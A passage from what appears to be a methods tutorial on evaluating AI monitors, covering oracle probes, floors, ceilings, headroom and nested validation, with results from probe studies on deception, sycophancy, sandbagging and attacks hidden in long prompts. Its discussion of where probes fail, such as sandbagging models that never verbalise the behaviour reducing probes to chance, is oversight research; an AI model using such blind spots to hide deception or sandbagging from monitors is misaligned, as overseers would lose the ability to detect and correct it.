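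A monitor's actions include the form of its verdict, such as a yes-or-no answer or a graded score. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, activation oracles based on Qwen models often answered "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one of them had an accuracy of 0.50, but its AUROC was 0.83 when the researchers ranked the same cases by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Comparing a probe's graded score with another monitor's yes-or-no answers therefore partly measures the difference in answer format.

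The deadline and the option of passing doubtful cases to a person also matter. In the auditor's example, it might be enough to declare that the oracle receives the transcript and the activations up to the last token of the reply and returns one graded score before the customer sees the reply, and that the evaluator will report AUROC and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Recording the state

Engineers would ideally save every layer at every token, but the files get large. The 40-layer model described earlier produces about 164 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so ten thousand conversations of 1,000 tokens each would fill 1.6 terabytes. Engineers therefore often save only a few layers or positions, or average over the tokens before saving, and a later probe can't recover what they left out.

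Positions that look equally reasonable can give different results. In the section-sign study, the researchers recorded activations at 11 points, from the start of the prompt into the answer. Their probes worked best just before the model began its reasoning. Even there, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks. Deeper into the reasoning, the scores on two of the benchmarks fell to about chance.

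The last token's activation may also contain too little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested an oracle on explaining why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens. The best single layer for training these oracles was 62% of the way through the model, but using five neighbouring layers together did better.

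The recorded numbers also depend on how the computer runs the model. Graphics processors add long sums in an order that varies with the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models, then applied them under other batch sizes and number formats. When the probes used the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed.

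Generated text was less stable, because a rounding difference can change which word the model chooses. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the texts differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with only 0.12% to 0.15% where the tokens still matched. The probes were therefore reacting to different text. The changes almost cancelled out in the accuracy figures, so Khatri recommends comparing verdicts case by case.

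An evaluator using an oracle probe should save the exact tokens and rerun the model on them, rather than regenerate the text. The evaluator should also record the batch size, number format and hardware. Checking for invalid numbers is also worthwhile. One of Khatri's models, Gemma-3-4B, produced values outside the range of another 16-bit format, so every vector from three of the four recorded depths was unusable.

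### Splitting the data

Most datasets contain several versions of the same case, such as paraphrases of a question or repeated attempts at a task. If the evaluator assigns rows to training and test data at random, versions of one case end up in both. For an agent that fails every attempt at half of its tasks and completes every attempt at the others, a probe that only identifies the task would have a perfect AUROC on new attempts at tasks from the training data, but 0.5 on new tasks.

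The Gemini researchers found a large overlap of this kind. They had made 2,147 long test prompts by inserting short malicious requests into large amounts of code, and 1,711 of these prompts matched requests in the training data. They excluded those and kept the other 436.

Keeping whole families of cases together prevents this, but the evaluator still has to decide what a family is. A robotics experiment shows how much that decision can affect the result. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that predict what the camera will show after each action. They trained simple readouts of one controller's internal state to detect when its planned action would probably fail and to choose a replacement. The controller alone succeeded 62.6% of the time on the test tasks. Success rose to 76.0% with readouts trained on other attempts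 at the same tasks, and to 69.8% with readouts trained without those tasks.

Both figures are legitimate, but an auditor who expects new kinds of deception needs the ceiling for unfamiliar scenarios. To measure it, the evaluator should put all conversations from one scenario on the same side of the split. If 5,000 replies come from 50 scenarios, the evaluator should also calculate the margin of error by resampling whole scenarios, because replies within one scenario are far from independent.

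### Fitting a ladder of probes

One probe's poor performance is weak evidence about what the state contains, so the evaluator should fit several probes, from simple to complex. The first can be logistic regression on one of the model's layers, with the usual penalty on large weights. Later probes can add a small neural network, learned attention over the tokens, and finally input from several layers at once.

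Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built such a ladder for detecting toxic prompts. All of their probes received every token and every layer but combined them differently. They measured F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most toxic prompts and raises few false alarms. On a small Llama model, simple pooling (about 3,000 parameters) had an F1 of 73.5, a probe that learned one importance weight for each token and layer (about 100,000 parameters) had 80.5, and a probe with full multi-head attention (about 35 million parameters) had 84.5. The order was the same on two other models. Multi-head attention added 4 points over the second probe on the Llama model and nearly 7 on one of the others, so there is no sign that F1 had reached its ceiling.

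The Gemini researchers' probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, show why the method of combining tokens matters so much. Some of their test prompts are close to a million tokens long. A malicious request that takes up 50 of those tokens contributes only 1/20,000 of an average over the whole prompt. The test error in the table is a weighted average over nine sets of prompts, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

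| Probe | Test error | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, taking the highest window | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, with long prompts in the training data | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
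| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 attention heads | 38.14% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

An evaluator who tried only the linear probe might conclude that the activations contain almost no trace of an attack buried in a long prompt. The window-based probe found nearly all of these attacks, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. Training on long prompts as well did slightly better but took 22 times the resources. The last row shows the opposite failure, false alarms, which occur because at least one of a million harmless tokens will nearly always look suspicious.

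Poor training can also lower a probe's score. The same researchers tried their designs on public datasets with Gemma-2 9B, an open model. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the figures were 0.67 and 0.99. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Standard logistic regression is an easy check on a more elaborate pipeline. If the elaborate probe does worse on validation data, its training probably needs fixing before anyone interprets its score.

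### Checking whether the score has levelled off

The evaluator can next retrain each probe on increasing amounts of data and plot the held-out score. Suppose the AUROC is 0.84 with 500 examples, 0.88 with 1,000, 0.90 with 2,000 and 0.91 with 4,000. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so if the pattern continued, the curve would level off near 0.92. This projection is only a guess, but it is more informative than the last score alone. If the last doubling had added 0.04, the evaluator could conclude only that the ceiling is probably well above the measured score.

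A flat curve for one type of probe may reflect the limits of that type. In the exclusive-or example, logistic regression scores 0.5 no matter how many training examples it gets. The evaluator therefore also needs to plot the score against the probe's capacity.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that extra probe capacity helped more on a harder task. When they trained probes on ELMo to predict each word's part of speech, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2%, and neural networks with one and two hidden layers both had 97.3%. The harder task was to find which other word each word depends on grammatically. On that task, accuracy kept rising with capacity, from 89.0% for a bilinear probe (the equivalent of linear for pairs of words) to 92.3% with one hidden layer and 93.9% with two. Training on a small part of the data also reduced accuracy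 much more on the harder task.

Similar performance from very different readouts is further evidence of a plateau. Activation oracles are far more complex than linear probes but, as mentioned earlier, don't clearly beat them on narrow tasks. This suggests that the probes' simplicity was not limiting their performance. Both readouts may still be limited by the same noisy labels or by activations taken from the wrong place.

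### How choosing the best probe inflates the score

Trying many layers and probe types makes it less likely that the estimate is too low. But if the evaluator uses the test data to choose which result to report, the estimate becomes too high.

Suppose 40 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set measures each with a standard error of 0.02. About 250 deceptive and 250 honest replies would give that precision. If the 40 errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest will on average be 2.16 standard errors above zero. The best layer will therefore appear to have an AUROC of about

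0.80 + 2.16 × 0.02 = 0.843

Against a monitor with an AUROC of 0.78, the apparent headroom is 6 points when the real headroom is 2.

In practice, the layers' errors are correlated, because all layers are scored on the same test cases and neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. An error that all layers share raises or lowers their scores together, so it doesn't make any one layer look better than the rest. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.9, the expected best score is 0.814 instead of 0.843. This may be why choosing the layer in hindsight made so little difference in the hallucination study by Lee and colleagues.

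Researchers can also choose among probes trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. The Gemini researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For the attention probe, this seed had a test error of 3.5%, while the best seed on the test data had 1.8%. For the window-based probe, the figures were 2.6% and 2.2%. Choosing seeds on the test data would therefore have made the attention probe look better than the window-based probe, instead of worse. The gap between the chosen seeds and the best ones is only partly luck, because the validation data contained no long prompts and so was a poor guide to some of the test sets.

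A search over many probe designs can also overfit the validation data. The same researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better ones, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The winning designs improved less on the test data than on the validation data. The researchers think part of the early progress came from exploiting noise in the validation scores, and they reduced this noise by averaging over several seeds.

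### Nested validation

The remedy is to choose the probe on some cases and score it on others. With plenty of data, the evaluator can set aside a test set and use it once. With less data, nested cross-validation uses every case for testing without letting any case influence the choice of the probe that scores it:

1. Divide the scenarios into, say, five groups and set one group aside.
2. Within the other four, use ordinary cross-validation to compare all layers, probe types and training settings, and choose the best combination.
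3. Refit that combination on all four groups and score it once on the group set aside.
4. Repeat until each group has had its turn, then average the five AUROCs.

The inner comparison has to cover every choice the evaluator would otherwise make by looking at results, including how to pool the tokens. Different rounds may select different layers, so the average describes the whole procedure rather than a particular probe. In the example with 40 equally good layers, its expected value would be 0.80, whichever layers were selected.

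Gao and colleagues checked such an estimate against new data. When they chose the features and settings for their robot readouts, they used nested cross-validation to estimate a gain of 2.5 percentage points per decision (95% interval 0.9 to 4.1). They then froze the readouts and tested them on 400 new situations, where the gain was 2.0 points (interval 0.7 to 3.4).

### Held-out oracles in best-of-N studies

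The same inflation occurs in research on best-of-N selection, where a system generates several candidate answers or actions and picks one. To measure how much selection could help, researchers often try every candidate and let an oracle keep the best outcome. If outcomes are partly random, the measured gain includes luck. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and each succeeds half the time. At least one will almost certainly succeed, so the oracle appears to raise the success rate by about 50 points, even though choosing between the candidates beforehand would make no difference.

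Gao and colleagues measured how much of an oracle's apparent gain was real. They saved the exact state of a robot simulator, started each of 16 candidate actions from it, and let the controller continue to the end. An oracle that chose and scored candidates on the same run appeared to gain 10.2 percentage points over a random choice. When the oracle instead chose using three runs of each candidate and its choice was scored on a fourth, the gain was 0.9 points.

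The held-out estimate tends to be too low, because three runs are a weak basis for choosing. The estimate from choosing and scoring on the average of all the runs tends to be too high. Gao and colleagues used these two estimates as bounds on a second set of tasks, with 17 runs per candidate. For one controller, between 24% and 52% of the apparent gain was available to a selector. The held-out method doesn't erase every gain. When the researchers displaced the planned actions by a few centimetres, so that the candidates really differed, 67% to 95% of the gain remained.

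The same reasoning gives a bracket for the best layer of an oracle probe:

average score of a layer chosen on other data ≤ true score of the best layer ≤ average of the highest test score

The left side holds because a layer chosen on other data can't be better than the best layer. The right side holds because the highest test score is at least as high as the best layer's test score. An evaluator can therefore report both the nested result and the best test result, as long as readers know that only the nested result is a fair estimate of what the procedure achieves. Both figures are still subject to sampling error, and neither corrects for a weak type of probe.

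A candidate program is either always correct or always incorrect, so rerunning it makes no difference. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) defines the oracle gap as the share of problems where at least one of several candidates is correct, minus the score of a reference such as the first candidate. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the first program was correct 72.3% of the time, and at least one of five was correct 84.1% of the time. The best practical selector, which ran each problem's public tests, chose a correct program 80.5% of the time, closing 69% of the gap.

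This oracle uses the official verdicts. Its score is an upper bound for anyone choosing among those five programs, but a selector may not have enough information to identify the correct one. An oracle probe must predict the label from the model's state, which is harder, so its score is a better guide to what a monitor could achieve.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, so a high score may reflect the probe's own learning rather than the model's state. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to separate the two. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

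The linear probe and the neural network with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on real tags. On random tags, the linear probe's accuracy was 71.2% and the neural network's was 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. The neural network could have learned the real tags largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and left its accuracy on real tags almost unchanged. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably help.

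Control accuracy also depends on the activations. The linear probe predicted random tags with 71.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer but about 65% from the second, presumably because word identity is easier to read from the first. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) was 74.5% accurate on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this needs less tuning than control tasks do.

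Hewitt and Liang wanted to learn what a representation encodes, but an evaluator estimating a ceiling wants the best prediction on new cases. Low selectivity is therefore no reason to reject an accurate oracle probe, provided nothing it memorised recurs in the test data. The evaluator can check this with a control task, giving all conversations in a scenario the same random label and training the same probe on these labels. If the split keeps scenarios apart, the held-out AUROC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher value means that information about the scenarios is leaking across the split.

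Other controls isolate a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps the labels of whole sequences, which preserves the pattern of labels within each sequence. On one task, the controls stayed at 50% accuracy while the real probes reached almost 100%.

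A control also needs the same selection process as the real probe. In the section-sign study, the researchers tried 18 readouts, or ways of questioning an activation oracle, and picked the one with the highest median AUROC on the test benchmarks, which was 0.632. The same model without its activation-oracle training scored 0.362 with that readout, giving the oracle an apparent advantage of 0.27. With its own best readout of the 18, the untrained version reached 0.580, and the advantage fell to 0.05.

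## Setting a floor and computing the headroom

The engineers' probe has an AUROC of 0.91 on deception, but a much cruder predictor might do almost as well. Suppose the chatbot's deceptive replies tend to be long, and ranking replies by word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.88. The probe improves on word count by only 3 points, and the auditor's monitor, at 0.78, does worse than word count. If word count gives 0.55 instead, the state contains a lot of information about deception that length doesn't, and the monitor already captures a good part of it. If an evaluator reports only the ceiling, readers can't tell which case applies.

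### Formulas for headroom and share recovered

Let *O* be the simple inputs the evaluator declares, such as reply length. As before, A(*Z*) is the best score any rule with input *Z* can reach, *H* is the recorded state, and *M* is the monitor's input.

- floor = A(*O*)
- ceiling = A(*H*), or A(*M*, *H*) for a combined oracle
- headroom = ceiling − monitor's score
- share recovered = (monitor's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

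The range is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, the denominator of the last formula. If *O* is empty, the floor is the score of random guessing, such as 0.5 for AUROC or 1% for recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In the earlier example of noisy bits, the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.90. If the monitor has an accuracy of 0.68, then

headroom = 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22

share recovered = (0.68 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 45%

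The best possible monitor with the same input would have an accuracy of 0.74, or a share of 60%. A better rule could therefore close 6 of the 22 points, and the other 16 would require better input. Neither formula separates the 6 points from the 16.

The share also depends on the metric. Suppose the monitor errs equally often on both classes, and the evaluator converts each verdict to the probability it implies and scores the result by R-squared. In this example, the ceiling is then 0.64 and the monitor's score is 0.13, so the share recovered is only 20%, even though the monitor is the same. The evaluator should compute the share with the metric that matters in deployment and state which metric was used.

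### Choosing the floor

The choice of floor affects the share but not the headroom. The next table shows this for the auditor's monitor and the engineers' probe, using invented floors.

| Floor inputs | Floor | Monitor | Ceiling | Headroom | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 68% |
| Reply length | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 58% |
| Reply length and topic | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 19% |

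All three shares are correct, but each measures the monitor against a different floor. The last row counts only what the monitor achieves beyond length and topic, both of which an auditor could compute in an afternoon. Someone who had already seen the results could choose a floor that made the monitor look good or bad, so Garg recommends declaring the floor inputs before looking at any probe score. Where no single floor is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting several, each adding inputs to the one before, as in the table.

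Such a sequence shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of floor. For the nonlinear probe of Othello-GPT's black, white and empty squares, the share is 72% when the floor uses only the move number and the square's position, but drops to 45% when the floor also uses which player placed each disc. By contrast, the share stayed between 69% and 71% across four increasingly detailed floors in a chemistry experiment, where Garg probed a fine-tuned model for one of a molecule's orbital energies.

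The evaluator should fit the floor as carefully as the oracle. Garg fits the same set of readouts (a linear one, two kinds of boosted trees and a neural network) to the floor inputs, the activations and the full input, picks the best readout for each on separate data, and scores it once. If the evaluator instead compares a tuned neural network on the activations with an untuned regression on reply length, part of the difference in scores comes from the tuning.

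### A simulation with exact floors and ceilings

With real data, evaluators can only estimate the floor and the ceiling. In Garg's simulated studies, both have exact values, which allows a direct test of whether the share recovered is informative. An activation probe takes the monitor's place in the formula, and the ceiling comes from the transformer's full input *I*. For a target *T* measured by R-squared, the definitions are

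floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

where E[Var(*T* | *O*)] is the variance that remains in the target, on average, for someone who has *O*.

Each simulated case contains 32 studies of the same effect. Every study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σ², which is larger for small or noisy studies. The transformer is never given τ², the variance of the true effect from study to study. The correct way to pool the studies is to weight each one by 1/(σ² + τ²), and the sum of the weights measures how precise the pooled result is. Garg trained probes to read the logarithm of this sum from the activations.

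The floor uses only the sampling variances as inputs. The full input also includes the reported estimates, whose scatter gives evidence about τ². A probe that beats the floor therefore shows that the activations contain information about τ² that the transformer derived from the estimates.

Garg then tested the trained transformers on the data dominated by sampling noise. In the largest of the five models, the probe's R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the model's own prediction error rose twelvefold. Both changes suggest that the internal representation broke down on unfamiliar data, but the floors and ceilings suggest another explanation.

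| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell because the shifted data contain less information about the target, and its distance from the ceiling shrank from 0.18 to 0.07. Similarly, for τ² itself, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the share went from 84% to 85%. The shares vary across five training runs with standard deviations of 4 to 8 percentage points, so the small rises are within the noise, but a large fall would have been visible.

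A steady share doesn't show that the model performed well on the new data, though. On familiar data, its error was within 3% of that of an estimator given τ². On shifted data, it was about twice as large. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because τ² is harder to infer from noisy studies. Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without τ², so we don't know how much of the increase was avoidable.

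### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues call their method of joining a baseline to the activations conditional probing. With the floor inputs as the baseline, it measures

conditional gain = A(*O*, *H*) − A(*O*)

In terms of usable information, the gain is how much the activations reduce the uncertainty that remains after the baseline.

The conditional gain has a floor but no ceiling, so a change in it can be misleading on its own. Garg's simulation estimated both the gain and the range with linear readouts. When the data shifted, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 and the range fell from 0.62 to 0.33, but the gain was 95% of the range both times. Someone who saw only the gain might conclude that the activations contained about half as much information as before.

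This ratio is a second version of the share recovered. It counts everything the activations add to the floor inputs, even if the activations have lost some of what those inputs contain. With ideal predictors, it can't be lower than the ordinary share. The difference between the two is the information in the floor inputs that the activations have lost, as a fraction of the range.

The same distinction applies to monitors. Suppose the floor from length and topic is 0.75, the ceiling is 0.91, and a monitor that ignores both has an AUROC of 0.70. Its share recovered is −31%. If combining its score with length and topic gives 0.80, the conditional share is +31%. The monitor is a poor replacement for length and topic but a useful addition to them, so an auditor who looked only at the share recovered would wrongly discard it.

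### A low ceiling inflates the share

If the oracle probe is weak, the estimated ceiling is too low, and the monitor looks better than it is on both measures. Suppose the true ceiling in the auditor's example is 0.96 and the engineers' probe reaches only 0.91. With a floor of 0.60, the evaluator computes a share of 58% instead of the true 50%, and a headroom of 13 points instead of 18.

Garg's linear readouts can be checked against an exact ceiling. On familiar data, the linear readout of the full input put the ceiling at only 0.63, so the linear probe's 0.60 appeared to recover 95% of the range. Against the exact ceiling of 0.82, the share is about 73%. The comparison of familiar and shifted data still held because the linear readout underestimated both ceilings, but the 95% alone would have suggested that almost no headroom remained.

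A floor that is too low also inflates the share, so failing to tune either reference predictor makes the monitor look better than it is. Choosing the oracle's layer on the test data has the opposite effect, because it raises the ceiling estimate and so lowers the share.

The ceiling can also be too high if the evaluator computes labels from the same data that the oracle receives. Garg met this problem with scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The target depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells, which has to be estimated from the data. To keep the ceiling predictor from repeating that calculation, Garg split the cells at random, estimated the variation from one half and took every predictor's input from the other. The same risk arises when a language model labels transcripts and a combined oracle reads those transcripts, because the oracle may learn the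 labelling rule rather than the behaviour.

The scGPT results also show that probes with very different raw scores can recover similar shares of the headroom. In one dataset, the probe's R-squared was 0.81, but simple measurements of how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced gave a floor of 0.60. In another, the probe's R-squared was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13. The probes recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom, respectively.

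### How the range vanishes

If the range is narrow, no monitor can recover much, and the evaluator needs to know why it is narrow. Garg proves that there are two mechanisms that narrow it. Both involve a hidden variable *Z* that affects the target, such as τ² in the simulation or, in the auditor's case, whether the chatbot is trying to mislead.

The floor rises toward the ceiling if the target hardly depends on *Z* once the simple inputs are known. For instance, if nearly every reply about refunds is deceptive and nearly every other reply is honest, the topic gives away the label, and detecting an intention to mislead adds almost nothing. If a unit change in *Z* changes the target by at most *L*, then

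range ≤ E[*L*² · Var(*Z* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

so the range disappears as *L* approaches zero, however clearly the state reveals *Z*.

The ceiling falls toward the floor if the available evidence *X* contains little about *Z*. This would happen if the engineers recorded activations at a token where the chatbot had not yet settled on a lie. If *Z* can change the target by at most *K* in total, and *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) is the information in nats that the evidence adds about *Z*, then

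range ≤ *K*² · *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) / (2 · Var(*T*))

When the simulated data shifted, the range shrank from 0.81 to 0.37. The floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.36, so about four-fifths of the loss came from weaker evidence.

Garg separated the mechanisms in a second simulation, based on gene measurements. Deleting a fraction of the molecule counts weakened the evidence, and a separate adjustment made the target less sensitive to the hidden variable. The range stayed wide only when the evidence was good and the target was sensitive.

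If the floor is high because the topic predicts the label, the evaluator needs a dataset with honest and deceptive replies on every topic. If the ceiling is low, new topics won't help, and the evaluator should first look for a better layer, token or probe.

### Four published probing studies

Garg also computed floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent. The inputs were crude descriptions of the text, mostly counts of short character or word sequences, and the readouts were trained only on the original probes' training data. Computing such a floor requires no access to the model, so an outside auditor could do it with transcripts and labels.

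Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes to read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2 models. Li and colleagues (2022) probed Othello-GPT for the board state. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and Chen and colleagues (2024) read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chatbot. The table lists some of the results, with R-squared for places and accuracy for the rest.

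| Target | Floor | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
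| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about where a place is. The probes on world places score well above this floor, but the probes on New York City places don't. The New York strings contain borough names and numbers, which help predict location from spelling. The larger Llama-2 model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's 0.22 is below the floor. These scores therefore can't show that the models represent the city's layout.

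Testing on a different kind of statement from those used in training can lower the floor, as the truth probes show. Within the datasets that compare two numbers, word and character counts predict whether a statement is true with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there means little. When both are trained on number comparisons and tested on translations from Spanish, the floor falls to chance while the probe still reaches 0.97. An evaluator of deception probes could likewise train the floor and the oracle on one kind of scenario and test both on another.

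Transfer can also push a floor far below chance. When Garg trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the same cues led to the wrong answers, and the floor's accuracy was 0.00. A share computed from that floor would be meaningless, so Garg compares the raw scores instead.

For the user attributes, every floor is between 0.92 and 0.98, and each attribute probe scores within the floor's margin of error. Other researchers generated the conversations by instructing language models to play users with given attributes, so the users' turns reveal the attributes. Part of the cue is the writing style of the model that produced the conversation. A floor trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. The chatbot may well represent its users, but this dataset can't show that it does.

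These shares are rougher than those from the simulation. The true ceilings are unknown except for Othello's, which is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg sets the others to 1 as well, which can only understate a positive share. The floors may have the opposite effect, since better readouts might raise them and so lower the shares. The evidence also comes from simulated tasks with transformers of at most 794,000 parameters and from language models released in 2023 or earlier. The algebra carries over to newer models, but the floors and shares may not.

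### When the probe depends on text

Text that gives away the label is common in studies of deliberate misbehaviour, because researchers often induce the behaviour with a system prompt, and a model that reasons before answering may write down what it is about to do. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes depend on such text when detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the tokens that reveal the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

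Activations at later tokens still depend on the earlier text, so removing the revealing tokens from a probe's input may not remove all of their influence. The researchers therefore also trained models that show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On those models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 (chance level) for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Training changes a model's activations as well as its text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, but it agrees with the filtering results.

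According to *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, researchers who evaluate monitors of a model's output routinely filter out this kind of text. If they compare such a monitor with a probe run on unfiltered text, part of the apparent headroom comes from the deleted text. For example, a text-only monitor that scored 0.55 on filtered transcripts would have 34 points of headroom against the unfiltered sandbagging probe, but negative headroom against the probe on models that don't verbalise the behaviour.

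If the monitor will see the system prompt and the reasoning in deployment, the evaluator should give them to both the monitor and the oracle, and add a text-based floor to show how much they reveal. If a real sandbagging model would have no such prompt and would keep its plan out of its reasoning, the evaluator should remove the prompt and the reasoning from the inputs to both.

### Controlling for output confidence

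A probe may also duplicate a number that the model already outputs. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the highest of these is a simple measure of its confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how much of a probe's success at predicting errors is not explained by this confidence.

The target is the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael predicts the loss from confidence and the length of the activation vector, using ordinary regression. A linear probe on one layer then learns to predict whether the loss is higher or lower than the regression implies. The probe's final score is a partial rank correlation, which removes whatever confidence and vector length explain from both the probe's outputs and the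 losses, then measures how well the remainders agree.

In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the raw correlation between probe and loss was 0.514. Controlling for confidence reduced it to 0.289, a 44% drop, and controlling for vector length had no further effect. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

Adding a control for the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, lowered GPT-2's figure from 0.289 to 0.211. Starting again from 0.289, Carmichael instead controlled for the output of a small neural network that predicts the loss from the model's last layer, which left 0.140. The tested readouts of the output side don't explain this remainder. A company could have obtained most of the raw score by logging a few output statistics, without training a probe.

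Whether the floor should include confidence depends on who will run the monitor. A company has the output probabilities, so its floor should include them. An auditor with only transcripts lacks them, so any improvement from confidence is part of the auditor's headroom. The company could make that improvement available by releasing one number per token.

The remainder also differs sharply between models. Models in the Pythia family were trained on nearly the same data with the same general recipe, but the correlation after the controls was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six of them and about 0.10 in the three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. In Llama models, it was 0.286 at 1 billion parameters and about 0.09 at 3 and 8 billion. More flexible probes did not raise the low correlations to the normal range. In one of the Pythia models with a low correlation, it fell from about 0.30 early in training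 to 0.106 by the end, although the model kept getting better at predicting text. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one model's ceiling applies to another, even within a family.

The cause is less certain than the title suggests. Every Pythia model with 24 layers also has 16 heads, and vice versa, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The Llama models differ in their training as well as their design. The target is token-level prediction error, which may behave differently from deception.

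One of Carmichael's checks gives a sense of how much training data an oracle needs. The probe on a small Qwen model scored about the same as a useless probe when it had fewer than about 450 training tokens per entry of the activation vector, and reached the normal range with more than 600. The low scores were nearly the same across random seeds, so consistency across seeds doesn't show that a ceiling estimate has enough data.

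Counts of the errors a probe catches also need a floor, because flagging at random catches some errors that another method missed. On question-answering tasks, Carmichael's probe caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence missed when each method flagged 20% of cases. In GPT-2's text prediction, the probe alone caught 14.9% of all errors at this flag rate, while random flagging would have caught 13.0%. Carmichael did not compute the random figure for the question-answering tasks, so the size of the probe's advantage over random flagging there is unknown.

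### Why the ratio is unstable in a narrow range

Suppose the floor is 0.60, the ceiling is 0.65 and the monitor scores 0.62 ± 0.02. The share recovered is 40%, but the uncertainty in the score moves it between 0% and 80%. In the example of noisy bits, where the gap between floor and ceiling is 0.40, the same uncertainty moves the share only between 40% and 50%.

The floor and the ceiling are estimates too. If *s* is the share recovered, and the errors in the three scores are small compared with the range, then

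error in share ≈ [error in monitor − *s* × (error in ceiling) − (1 − *s*) × (error in floor)] / range

If all three scores have independent standard errors of 0.02, the standard error of the share in the narrow example is about 49 percentage points. In practice, Garg's user attributes had a range of only 0.02 to 0.08, and probes within a few points of the floor had shares from −117% to 27%. Garg disregards those ratios and uses the raw scores instead.

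Measuring all three scores on the same test cases can reduce this error, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together. If an unusually easy set of cases raises all three by the same amount, the errors in the formula cancel completely, since *s* and 1 − *s* add up to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error in the narrow example drops from 49 points to about 16.

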